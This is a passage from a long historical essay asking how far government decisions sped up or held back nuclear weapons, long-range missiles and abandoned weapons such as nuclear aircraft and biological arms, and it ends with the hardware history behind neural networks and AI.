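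Frisch and Peierls's estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed was far too low, though *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds their analysis fundamentally sound. The British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists, to check it. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds would be enough and that Britain could have a bomb in two to three years.

The report changed minds in Washington. James Conant, a chemist who helped run American war research, had wanted to shelve the uranium project until the war was over. In September 1941 he said that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first" (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014). President Roosevelt told his advisers in October to explore the idea and gave his formal approval in January 1942. The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars and employed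 about 130,000 people at its peak. The British committee had dismissed plutonium as a route to the bomb, according to *The Manhattan Project*, but the Americans pursued every promising method at once, and the first bomb they tested used plutonium.

Nobody knows how long the Americans would have hesitated without the British report. A delay of only eight months would have moved the first test to March 1946, and the war with Japan might well have ended without the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

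The Soviet Union was the second country to test an atomic bomb, four years and six weeks after the United States. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian explains that Soviet physicists could make progress on their own. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated a critical mass of ten kilograms. Their result was not fully independent, because they had started from a paper by Peierls that was also a basis for the memorandum.

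A British spy sent the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941, but Soviet leaders did not act on it at first, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. In May 1945 the project's leaders asked for only about 400 more staff for the main laboratory, although they knew that an American test was coming. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book, Soviet leaders still felt no urgency.

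Stalin responded to Hiroshima by ordering a crash programme two weeks later. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium. The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. It was still twenty months behind the Soviet government's own schedule, as Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. American intelligence had expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to the CIA.

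The four-year gap therefore understates the effect of the American decision. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, report that Fuchs is thought to have saved the Soviet Union one or perhaps two years. The Soviet crash programme, which began because the Americans had used a bomb, shortened the gap by more. If Stalin had waited until 1950 to order a bomb, and it had then taken five and a half years without stolen designs, the Soviet bomb would have come around 1955, ten years after the American one.

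Britain's own project is a reason to lower the estimate. The British government decided in 1941 to build a bomb, but in 1943 it put its own work aside to join the Americans. Without an American project to join, Britain would probably have continued as fast as the war allowed. After it resumed in earnest in 1947, it needed less than six years to build a bomb, though its scientists had by then learned a great deal at Los Alamos. A British bomb around 1950 seems plausible. The American commitment thus probably brought the atomic bomb forward by roughly four to eight years. That is a short time in the history of technology, but without it the bomb would probably have come too late for the Second World War.

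### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and his allies in Washington pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the group.

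The eight advisers who attended reported on 30 October 1949. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, and all of them hoped the world could avoid it. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to ask other countries to make the same pledge. The advisers believed that the American stock of atomic bombs would be a sufficient reply if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb anyway.

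President Truman asked three senior officials for a recommendation on the hydrogen bomb, and on 31 January 1950 he met them for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it. They nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop it.

The hydrogen bomb design Truman had committed the country to did not work. Teller's plan was to heat one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with an atomic bomb and let the fusion reaction spread along it. Within months the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant found that starting the reaction would take enormous amounts of tritium, an even heavier form. The same reactors made tritium and plutonium, and making a kilogram of tritium took reactor capacity that could have produced the plutonium for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Fermi and Ulam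 then calculated that the reaction would probably die out anyway, because the fuel would lose heat faster than the reaction generated it.

Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using the force of an atomic bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel. Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation to compress it. A full-scale test of the design, called Mike, released the energy of ten million tons of TNT on 1 November 1952. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote that year that the idea had come from a series of accidents, and that the earlier calculations would have led almost any scientist to give up. He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if Soviet scientists had taken a similar course.

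They reached the same idea within about fourteen months of Mike. How long the Soviet Union took to catch up depends on which of its bombs counts:

| Soviet test | Date | Yield | Time after Mike |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Layer cake" | 12 August 1953 | 400 kilotons | 9 months |
| Two-stage bomb | 22 November 1955 | 1.6 megatons | 3 years |

The first device, the layer cake, used ordinary explosives to squeeze alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, and about 80 percent of its energy came from splitting atoms. In *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990), Bethe rejected the popular claim that the Soviet Union had been only ten months behind the United States and put the gap at three years. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) defends the layer cake as a practical weapon that aircraft could drop, while the American Mike device was an 80-ton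 experiment. But the layer cake gave the Soviet Union little that a large atomic bomb could not, and the Americans had tested a 500-kiloton bomb without any fusion two weeks after Mike. Three years is the fairer figure for the capability that alarmed people, a bomb of almost unlimited power.

Whether the Soviet Union would have taken longer without American help is still in dispute. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, when its scientists were still working on the design that failed, so Bethe thought his information would only have misled the Soviets. Teller replied that the new design was closer to the old one than Bethe believed, and that Fuchs had worked on an early version of compression by radiation. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that information from Fuchs in 1948 led Soviet leaders to enlarge their hydrogen bomb project. Even if the design was wrong, the information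 may have helped by convincing them that the United States was serious about building the bomb.

Mike's fallout may have been more useful. Heavy atoms in a strongly compressed bomb absorb unusually many neutrons, so the debris contains elements that reveal the compression. Hirsch and Mathews argue that Soviet scientists could have learned the secret this way. British scientists told Bethe that they had done this with debris the Americans had given them from the Soviet test of 1955. The Soviet Union is less likely to have done so. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind the layer cake, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after Mike to look for traces of the bomb, and that a chemist poured the sample away by mistake.

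Declassified Soviet documents suggest that the Soviet discovery was largely independent. A memo that Sakharov and Zeldovich wrote in January 1954 shows an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy box and a layer cake to be compressed at the other. The Soviet designers had been trying to squeeze the layer cake harder than ordinary explosives could, so an atomic bomb was a natural next step. Wellerstein and Geist add that even after their own success, Soviet scientists remained unsure whether the American bombs worked in the same way. The documents are good evidence that the design wasn't stolen, but Mike may still have encouraged the search, because its ten-megaton explosion showed everyone that a better method existed.

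In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a former director of one of the American weapons laboratories, estimates what would have happened if Truman had taken his advisers' advice. He assumes that the Soviet Union would still have tested its layer cake in August 1953, and that the Americans would then have started a crash programme. With faster computers and more experimental results than in 1950, they would have reached something like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956. York thinks that without Mike to spur them on, Soviet scientists would probably not have tested a true superbomb until 1957 or 1958.

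The disagreement about Soviet independence matters little for the date of the first superbomb. If Soviet scientists did not need Mike, the first would have been Soviet, in November 1955. If they did need it, the first would have been American, within a few months of that date. Either way, Truman's decision brought the weapon forward by about three years. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested that without Teller's unusual personality the hydrogen bomb might have come later and under better political controls. On these estimates, the delay would have been about three years, unless the Americans had missed the crucial idea in this alternative history or the two governments had used the delay to reach an agreement.

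### Whether both countries could have stopped

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the United States and the Soviet Union could in principle have agreed to ban thermonuclear tests. Truman's advisers had said that nobody could be confident in a hydrogen bomb without testing it. Each country could detect a large test from outside the other's territory, as the Americans had just detected the first Soviet atomic test, so a ban would not have needed inspectors, whom Stalin would never have admitted. Fermi and Rabi had made most of this argument in 1949, but nobody in the government asked them to develop it, and there is no sign that Truman ever considered it.

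Bundy thinks Truman decided correctly between the two options he was given, and doubts that Stalin would have accepted the third, an agreement. York also puts the chance of success at much less than even. The best evidence that an agreement would have failed comes from Sakharov, who wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness.

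But keeping the offer open through 1950 would have delayed nothing, because American scientists had no workable design until early 1951. A ban would have required the Americans to give up more once they began testing small fusion reactions that spring, and the two countries would have had to settle which experiments it covered. One of the tests was of "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. The advisers who had opposed the Super strongly supported boosting.

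A later chance came in 1952, when Vannevar Bush, who had run American science during the war, urged the secretary of state to postpone the Mike test and seek a test ban first. The secretary thought the programme had too much momentum to stop. Stalin died in March 1953, so a five-month delay would have left the decision to new leaders in both countries. By then, though, the Soviet Union was close to testing its layer cake, and its new leaders would have had to give that weapon up. The date of the hydrogen bomb clearly depended on decisions, but neither government could have moved it by much more than three years alone, and it is doubtful that the two could have done so together.

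### The long-range missile

In April 1946 the US Army Air Forces hired the aircraft maker Convair to study a ballistic missile with a range of 5,000 miles. In July 1947, weeks before they became the independent Air Force, they cancelled the project to save money but kept funding winged missiles that flew like pilotless bombers. Convair used its remaining funds to launch three small rockets in 1948 to test swivelling engines like those it later used on Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

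Work on Atlas began on a small budget in 1951. The Air Force asked for a missile that would land within 1,500 feet of its target half the time, which no available guidance system could do at intercontinental range. In late 1953 Trevor Gardner, a civilian official in the Air Force department, set up a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann to review the problem. The committee reported in February 1954 that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for a missile to carry and powerful enough to make such accuracy unnecessary. It recommended accepting a miss of two or three nautical miles. An analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, reached much the same conclusion that month.

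The hydrogen bomb made less accurate missiles useful. A 20-kiloton atomic bomb wrecks ordinary buildings within about 1.6 kilometres, and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb within about six. If half the warheads land within three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) of the aim point, the formula for kill probability gives the atomic bomb about a 6 percent chance of wrecking a building there and the hydrogen bomb about 55 percent. If half land within 1,500 feet (460 metres), the atomic bomb is almost certain to succeed. The Air Force's demand for that accuracy made sense for the bombs of 1947, but by 1953 it was blocking a missile that engineers could build.

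The political scientist Edmund Beard (1976), in *Developing the ICBM*, argued that the United States could have had the missile considerably earlier. He blamed the organisation and beliefs of the Air Force, whose leaders had made their careers in bombers and did not want a weapon without a pilot. MacKenzie largely agrees. He describes how Gardner, von Neumann and General Bernard Schriever, who took over the programme in 1954, had to win political support for the missile as well as develop it, because although it was feasible, none of the people who controlled the money wanted it.

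There are good reasons to doubt that an ICBM was possible by 1950, and a determinist can argue that it had to wait for other inventions. Before Mike nobody could count on a light hydrogen bomb. Engineers also had to find out how to stop a warhead from burning up during re-entry, and American researchers worked out only in the early 1950s that a blunt shape was best. But the wait for these inventions doesn't explain why the Air Force spent so little on engines and test flights in the meantime, or why it kept its old accuracy requirement for more than a year after Mike. If it had kept the 1946 project going and reconsidered the requirement as soon as Mike succeeded, it could perhaps have had an ICBM two or three years earlier.

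The Soviet Union had less reason to wait. Its bombers could barely reach the United States, while American bombers could attack it from bases in Europe and Asia. Dafoe's theory of competition predicts stronger pressure to build the missile on the Soviet side, which had no good substitute for it. In May 1954, the same month the Air Force gave Atlas its highest priority, the Soviet government ordered work on its own ICBM, the R-7. By Sakharov's account, its designers made it large enough for a heavy warhead that he had proposed and that never went into service. The R-7 first flew successfully on 21 August 1957, although its dummy warhead broke up on re-entry. Six weeks later a version of it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

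Atlas flew its full range on 28 November 1958, fifteen months after the Soviet R-7. The United States had committed to Atlas long before the R-7 flew, so the two missiles were developed almost independently, although both countries had learned from captured German rocket engineers and the von Neumann committee had worried about Soviet progress. Without the R-7, the world would therefore have had its first ICBM little more than a year later. The Air Force's earlier neglect of long-range missiles probably caused a longer delay, which is easy to miss because this estimate starts from the programmes that governments actually ran.

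China was the next country to fly a missile over a full intercontinental range, in 1980, so the simple version of the estimate is that the two superpowers together brought the ICBM forward by 23 years. But the long wait was due more to how few countries needed an ICBM than to how hard it was to build. Britain and France could hit Moscow with missiles of much shorter range, and China was poor and had nearer enemies to deal with first.

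## Weapons that governments gave up or never built

The United States and the Soviet Union could perhaps have delayed the hydrogen bomb by a few years, but neither gave it up. Governments cancelled other weapons after years of work, banned them by treaty, or never started on them. If competition fixed the path of technology, few of these other weapons would have been worth having.

### How researchers find the missing cases

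In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law site Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas surveys cases of technological restraint, meaning decisions to delay, limit or abandon a technology that somebody could have pursued. By his count there are about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more investigation. He groups the cases by cause. Some technologies came late because nobody noticed an easy improvement. Weavers, for example, worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other projects ended because of cost, treaties, public pressure or quarrels between departments.

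The causes are the least reliable part of the list. Early electric cars had batteries that stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. This is a simpler explanation for the loss of their early share of the American market than the one Maas gives, that petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. But Maas is right that people often make the opposite mistake and assume that a weapon a government dropped could never have worked.

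AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not have fallen directly on it, so a government that cancels a bomber because it is too heavy does not qualify. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature. For each case they investigate, they record who held back, for how long, why, and how much value they gave up.

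So far, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases, none of them weapons: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Weapons appear only among the cases that AI Impacts has not investigated. Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from the three cases in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, but his main doubt about these lessons is that it is unclear who could have captured the gains. For example, cheaper clean power saves lives, but the company that builds the reactor earns nothing from most of those lives. Weapons are a better test in this respect, because a state that builds a decisive weapon gets most of the advantage itself.

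### Nuclear aircraft, Project Pluto and radioactive dust

The American military began work on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946, hoping for an aircraft that could stay in the air for days. Engineers in Idaho ran jet engines on heat from a reactor. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted B-36 bomber made 47 flights with a reactor on board, but ordinary engines powered the plane, and the crew sat in an 11-ton shielded compartment. In December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week reported, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear bomber. President Kennedy still cancelled the programme in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion, and told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. By then ordinary bombers could refuel in the air, and three B-52s had flown round the world without landing in 1957.

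From 1957, in Project Pluto, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California developed a ramjet for a nuclear-powered missile. A ramjet takes in air at high speed, heats it and blows it out at the back, and in this one an unshielded reactor supplied the heat. The missile was to fly close to the ground at three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs on one target after another. In May 1964 a full-size engine ran for five minutes on the ground and produced about 500 megawatts. Six weeks later the Pentagon cancelled the project, which had cost about 260 million dollars.

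The United States cancelled Pluto, its planned nuclear-powered cruise missile, mainly because of ballistic missiles. They could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour, while Pluto would have taken two hours or more, and nobody could shoot them down. Officials also feared that Pluto would provoke the Soviet Union into building its own version, and no one had a good plan for flight-testing a radioactive missile that might go off course.

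Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In May 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, reported on the military uses of splitting uranium and listed radioactive dust first, ahead of the bomb. The US Army tested radiological munitions in the Utah desert from 1949 to 1952. They used tantalum-182, which loses half its radioactivity in about 115 days, so a stockpile keeps only a ninth of its strength after a year. Replacing the tantalum would have required reactors that were also needed to make plutonium. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all dropped the idea. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban such weapons, but it never came into force.

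### Missile defence under the 1972 treaty

A defence against ballistic missiles is expensive because it has to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose an interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, and the defender fires two at each warhead. If the chances are independent, the defence stops 96 percent of warheads, and 40 out of 1,000 still get through. The attacker can overcome the defence by adding warheads or cheap decoys.

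In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each of them 100 interceptors at each of two sites. They cut this to one site each in 1974. The treaty also forbade them to develop or test space-based interceptors. The American system, Safeguard, cost about $6 billion. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the next day the House of Representatives voted to shut it down. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

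President Reagan revived the idea in 1983 with a programme that spent some 30 billion dollars over the following decade. Maas lists three of its projects, Excalibur, Zenith Star and Brilliant Pebbles, among those that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. Treaty commitments did matter, because Congress insisted on a strict reading of the testing ban. But Excalibur, a planned laser powered by a nuclear explosion, also had serious technical problems, and by the early 1990s the Soviet attack that all three projects were meant to stop had become very unlikely. AI Impacts lists Excalibur separately from the technologies it classes as resisted temptations.

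### The nuclear states that Kennedy expected

By March 1963 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Kennedy told a press conference that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. Nine countries have them today. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, so 22 to 29 of them did not lead to an arsenal that still exists.

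Kennedy warned of what would happen if diplomacy failed, and used his forecast to argue for a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The forecast may therefore have helped prevent what it predicted. Forecasters of the time also relied heavily on which countries had the scientists and industry to build a bomb, and gave less weight to which of them would want one.

Countries gave up their nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, worked towards a bomb for two decades and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s after the United States threatened its alliance and its access to finance. Taiwan stopped in 1988, when a senior scientist defected and the United States insisted that the programme be dismantled. Argentina and Brazil, which had suspected each other for years, set up a joint inspection agency in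 1991. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs, as its president revealed in 1993. Iraq's programme ended because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

### Biological weapons and MIRV

President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. His advisers thought that these weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned biological weapons for all countries that joined.

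The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. From 1973 it built a network of laboratories and factories, called Biopreparat, under the cover of a civilian drug industry. By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

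The convention had no inspections, and Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, so it did little to reassure either side. Korzekwa gives the Soviet programme as his best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical. The programme is also hard for determinists to explain, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, which were a better weapon for almost any purpose.

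The United States openly developed MIRV, which lets one missile attack several targets, and first tested it in August 1968. Scientists and senators warned that it would make a first strike more attractive. In April 1970 the Senate voted by a large majority for a joint freeze on testing, but the Air Force began installing MIRVed missiles two months later. When the American and Soviet governments discussed a ban that spring, the Americans proposed banning tests and allowing on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested MIRV, wanted to ban production but not testing, so each side's proposal would have hurt the other more than itself.

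The political scientist Ted Greenwood, in *Making the MIRV* (1975), found no single cause for the American decision to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile, a system known as MIRV. Almost everyone with influence had some reason to approve. The Navy wanted to get past missile defences, the Air Force wanted to hit more targets, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could use MIRV to refuse the Air Force more missiles. Engineers already knew how to release several satellites from one rocket. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences removed one of the main arguments for MIRV, but the programme continued. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles, which raised the number of targets they could attack from 1,046 to about 6,600. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Henry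 Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

### Were the abandoned weapons worth having?

The obvious objection is that governments gave up only weapons that did not work or that they could easily replace. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for building the means to halt dangerous AI worldwide, concedes that past halts often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits.

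Each case in the table is judged by what governments knew when they decided. The table includes the American renunciation of biological weapons but leaves out the two failures, because nobody held back in those cases.

| What governments gave up | Did it work? | Substitute at the time | Does the objection explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Not usefully | Refuelled bombers, missiles | Yes |
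| Project Pluto | The engine did | Ballistic missiles | Yes |
| Radiological weapons | Poorly | Atomic bombs | Yes |
| American biological weapons | Partly | Nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Large missile defences | Against small attacks at most | Deterring attack by threatening to retaliate | Mostly |
| National nuclear arsenals | Yes, for countries able to finish one | An ally's nuclear weapons, for some countries | Only in part |

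The objection fully explains four of the six cases. Missile defence is less clear, because each superpower worried enough about the other's defences to want a treaty, so they were not both sure that defences were useless.

National nuclear arsenals are the hardest case for the objection to explain. West Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea could rely on American nuclear weapons as a substitute for their own, but Britain and France had the same protection and still built the bomb. The substitute made it possible to go without the bomb, and domestic politics and pressure from Washington helped decide which countries did. Taiwan ended its weapons programme even though it faced a nuclear-armed rival that claimed its territory and its formal defence treaty with the United States had ended in 1980. Sweden also ended its programme. It had a powerful neighbour and no formal ally, though it expected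 some American help in a war. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory by 1996 in return for assurances that Russia broke in 2014. It is weaker evidence because it did not control the launch codes and would have needed years to build its own arsenal.

That leaves perhaps two or three countries that clearly passed up a decisive advantage without a reliable substitute. A stronger country made the decision for Taiwan, which a determinist could describe as ordinary competition, but an identifiable actor still changed the path on purpose. The table includes no decisive, irreplaceable type of weapon that every country able to build it gave up.

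### How long restraint lasts

Pluto's central idea, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, came back after 54 years when President Putin announced the Burevestnik in March 2018. He presented it as an answer to American missile defences, which the United States had been free to expand since it left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. According to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), Western analysts counted at least 13 tests by 2019, of which only two partly succeeded. In 2019 an explosion at a test site near Nyonoksa, which observers commonly link to the missile, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, and two more people died later.

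In October 2025 Russia's chief of staff reported a flight of 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, an average of some 930 kilometres an hour. This is slower than sound and about a quarter of Pluto's intended speed. Putin then declared testing complete, but in August 2026 analysts saw support ships and both of Russia's flight-tracking aircraft in position for what looked like another test. The objection about usefulness applies here too, because Russia already has ballistic missiles that reach the United States much faster. A government can revive a weapon for prestige or as a bargaining chip even when the military case against it still holds.

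Large-scale missile defence has returned as well. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national shield, later named Golden Dome, with planned interceptors in orbit. Satellites in low orbit move constantly, so only a few are close enough to hit a missile during the minutes its engines burn. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, reports an American Physical Society estimate that stopping a single modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors, and multiplies this by about 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million. That total is probably too high, since missiles fired from distant places would be within reach of different satellites, but missiles fired from the same field would be within reach of the same few.

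The cost estimates differ widely, probably because they assume different systems. Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026) gives the Pentagon's figure of 185 billion dollars and the Congressional Budget Office's figure of 1.2 trillion. Wilkins cites an estimate of 3.6 trillion over 20 years from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the whole plan in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (October 2026) described a more limited purpose than a shield against everything. Companies are competing to build the interceptors, although the constellation does not yet exist, as Scoles (2026) notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*.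 The treaty's ban on such weapons lasted 30 years, and the arithmetic that made both governments willing to sign it has changed much less than the politics.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. By 2014 the United States had cut its Minuteman missiles to one warhead each, and no treaty now stops it from putting the others back. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia started to deploy the Sarmat, a heavy silo missile designed to carry ten or more warheads.

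Other limits have held for longer. Nobody has put a nuclear-powered bomber into service in the 65 years since Kennedy's decision, and the number of nuclear states has grown by only one, North Korea, since the 1990s. Informal restraint can break down more easily. Korzekwa describes how scientists avoided research on cooling the planet until 2006, when the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. The number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

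### Forgetting how to build a bomb

Building a nuclear bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. If designers retire without training successors, that knowledge is lost. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that people are largely wrong when they say, as they often do, that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented and so any country that gives them up could soon build them again.

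Their best evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the work. The initial plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Gun makers, explosives experts and metalworkers had to solve problems that the physicists had thought trivial. Even with stolen plans, the Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it, and Britain took longer still.

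The comparison with the Soviet Union is weaker than it looks because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi say, the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. An unknown part of its four years was therefore spent building factories rather than acquiring skills. The first seven countries to test a nuclear bomb all succeeded on their first attempt. Losing the skills would slow a country that wanted to rearm, but probably would not stop it.

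In the book version of the argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons for caution. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible, they could learn some of the skills in other industries, and they might get by with a much cruder device. They still think rebuilding would take long enough for other countries to notice, provided that someone controls the plutonium and enriched uranium. The sociologist Brian Martin complains in a review that they interviewed dozens of weapons designers and apparently nobody from the peace movement, which had been working on abolition for decades. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes the idea further by treating disarmament as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

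Something close to their prediction later happened by accident. Around 2000 the United States decided to refurbish the Navy's 100-kiloton Trident warheads and found that it could no longer make a material in them, code-named Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how they made it in the 1980s, and that almost all the experts had left. Relearning the process took years and millions of dollars. The effort succeeded, but it had a large budget and laboratories that had never closed, and a disarmed country would start without either.

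### The conditions that AI lacks

Maas thinks unilateral restraint is easier when a technology needs a long series of steps with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable along the way. It also helps if one institution owns the whole project and the public dislikes the technology. He finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI. He adds that AI lacks many of the features that have made international bans on weapons possible, though he does not go through them.

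The military cases mostly fit Maas's conditions. The nuclear aircraft produced nothing useful for 15 years, and one president could end it. MIRV used parts that engineers had already developed for satellites, and it had several powerful sponsors. The Soviet biological programme shows a drawback of single ownership, because the institution that could have stopped it could also hide it from a public that would have objected. Maas published his list in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI companies have since found many more ways to earn money from unfinished systems, which makes the nuclear aircraft an even less encouraging precedent.

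## What was chosen and what was not in AI progress so far

Historians of the hydrogen bomb can read declassified memos from both superpowers, but companies hold most of the records of modern AI, so judgements about how AI would otherwise have developed are rougher. Still, researchers published most of the early work, release dates are public, and outside groups have run hundreds of models through the same tests.

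By the 1980s, researchers in several countries were working on machines that learn from examples, so whether anyone would build them was the most settled of the five questions. The other four were much less settled: when the machines would work well, what form they would take, what they would learn to do first and who would own them.

### Chips made for video games

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units. Developers train them by backpropagation, a method that works out how much each number in the network contributed to a mistake and adjusts that number slightly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with the type of network that later learned to recognise images. Most of the field took more than two decades after that to accept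 that neural networks were promising.

Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, blames the computers. A neural network needs a huge number of small multiplications, most of them independent of one another. An ordinary processor does them largely in sequence and loses time fetching numbers from memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers developed for video games, can do thousands at once, because drawing a picture uses much the same arithmetic. Researchers began training networks on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

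Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the machines and software of the day, whether or not it is the best idea. Until the 1980s most AI researchers wrote logical rules by hand. That approach suited the popular programming languages, and governments and firms built special computers for it.

Firms could have built chips for neural networks sooner, and a few tried around 1990. Hooker thinks Moore's law, the shared forecast that kept ordinary chips improving, discouraged investment in alternatives. A new chip took two or three years to develop, and by then the next ordinary chips would have wiped out much of its advantage.

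Any estimate of the delay this caused is a guess. If a special chip does the arithmetic of neural networks 30 times as fast as an ordinary one, its advantage equals about five doublings, or ten years of Moore's law. A government that had steadily funded such chips in the 1990s might have seen the results of 2012 several years early, though it would also have needed the huge collections of images that the web later supplied. If nobody had wanted video games, somebody would have had to pay for the chips based on the theory alone, and the breakthrough might have come years later.

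A determinist can answer that neural networks eventually succeeded despite decades without suitable hardware. But ideas that never got suitable hardware are hard to see. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. They may be worse than the standard design, and Hooker admits that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

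The same problem may affect current models. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for today's language models could lock out text diffusion, a technique that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Chip makers need a product to stay useful for at least three years, so they design for methods that already have customers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write methods for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. In principle, then, people who can wait for those chips could steer the direction of progress.

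### A field that stopped broadening

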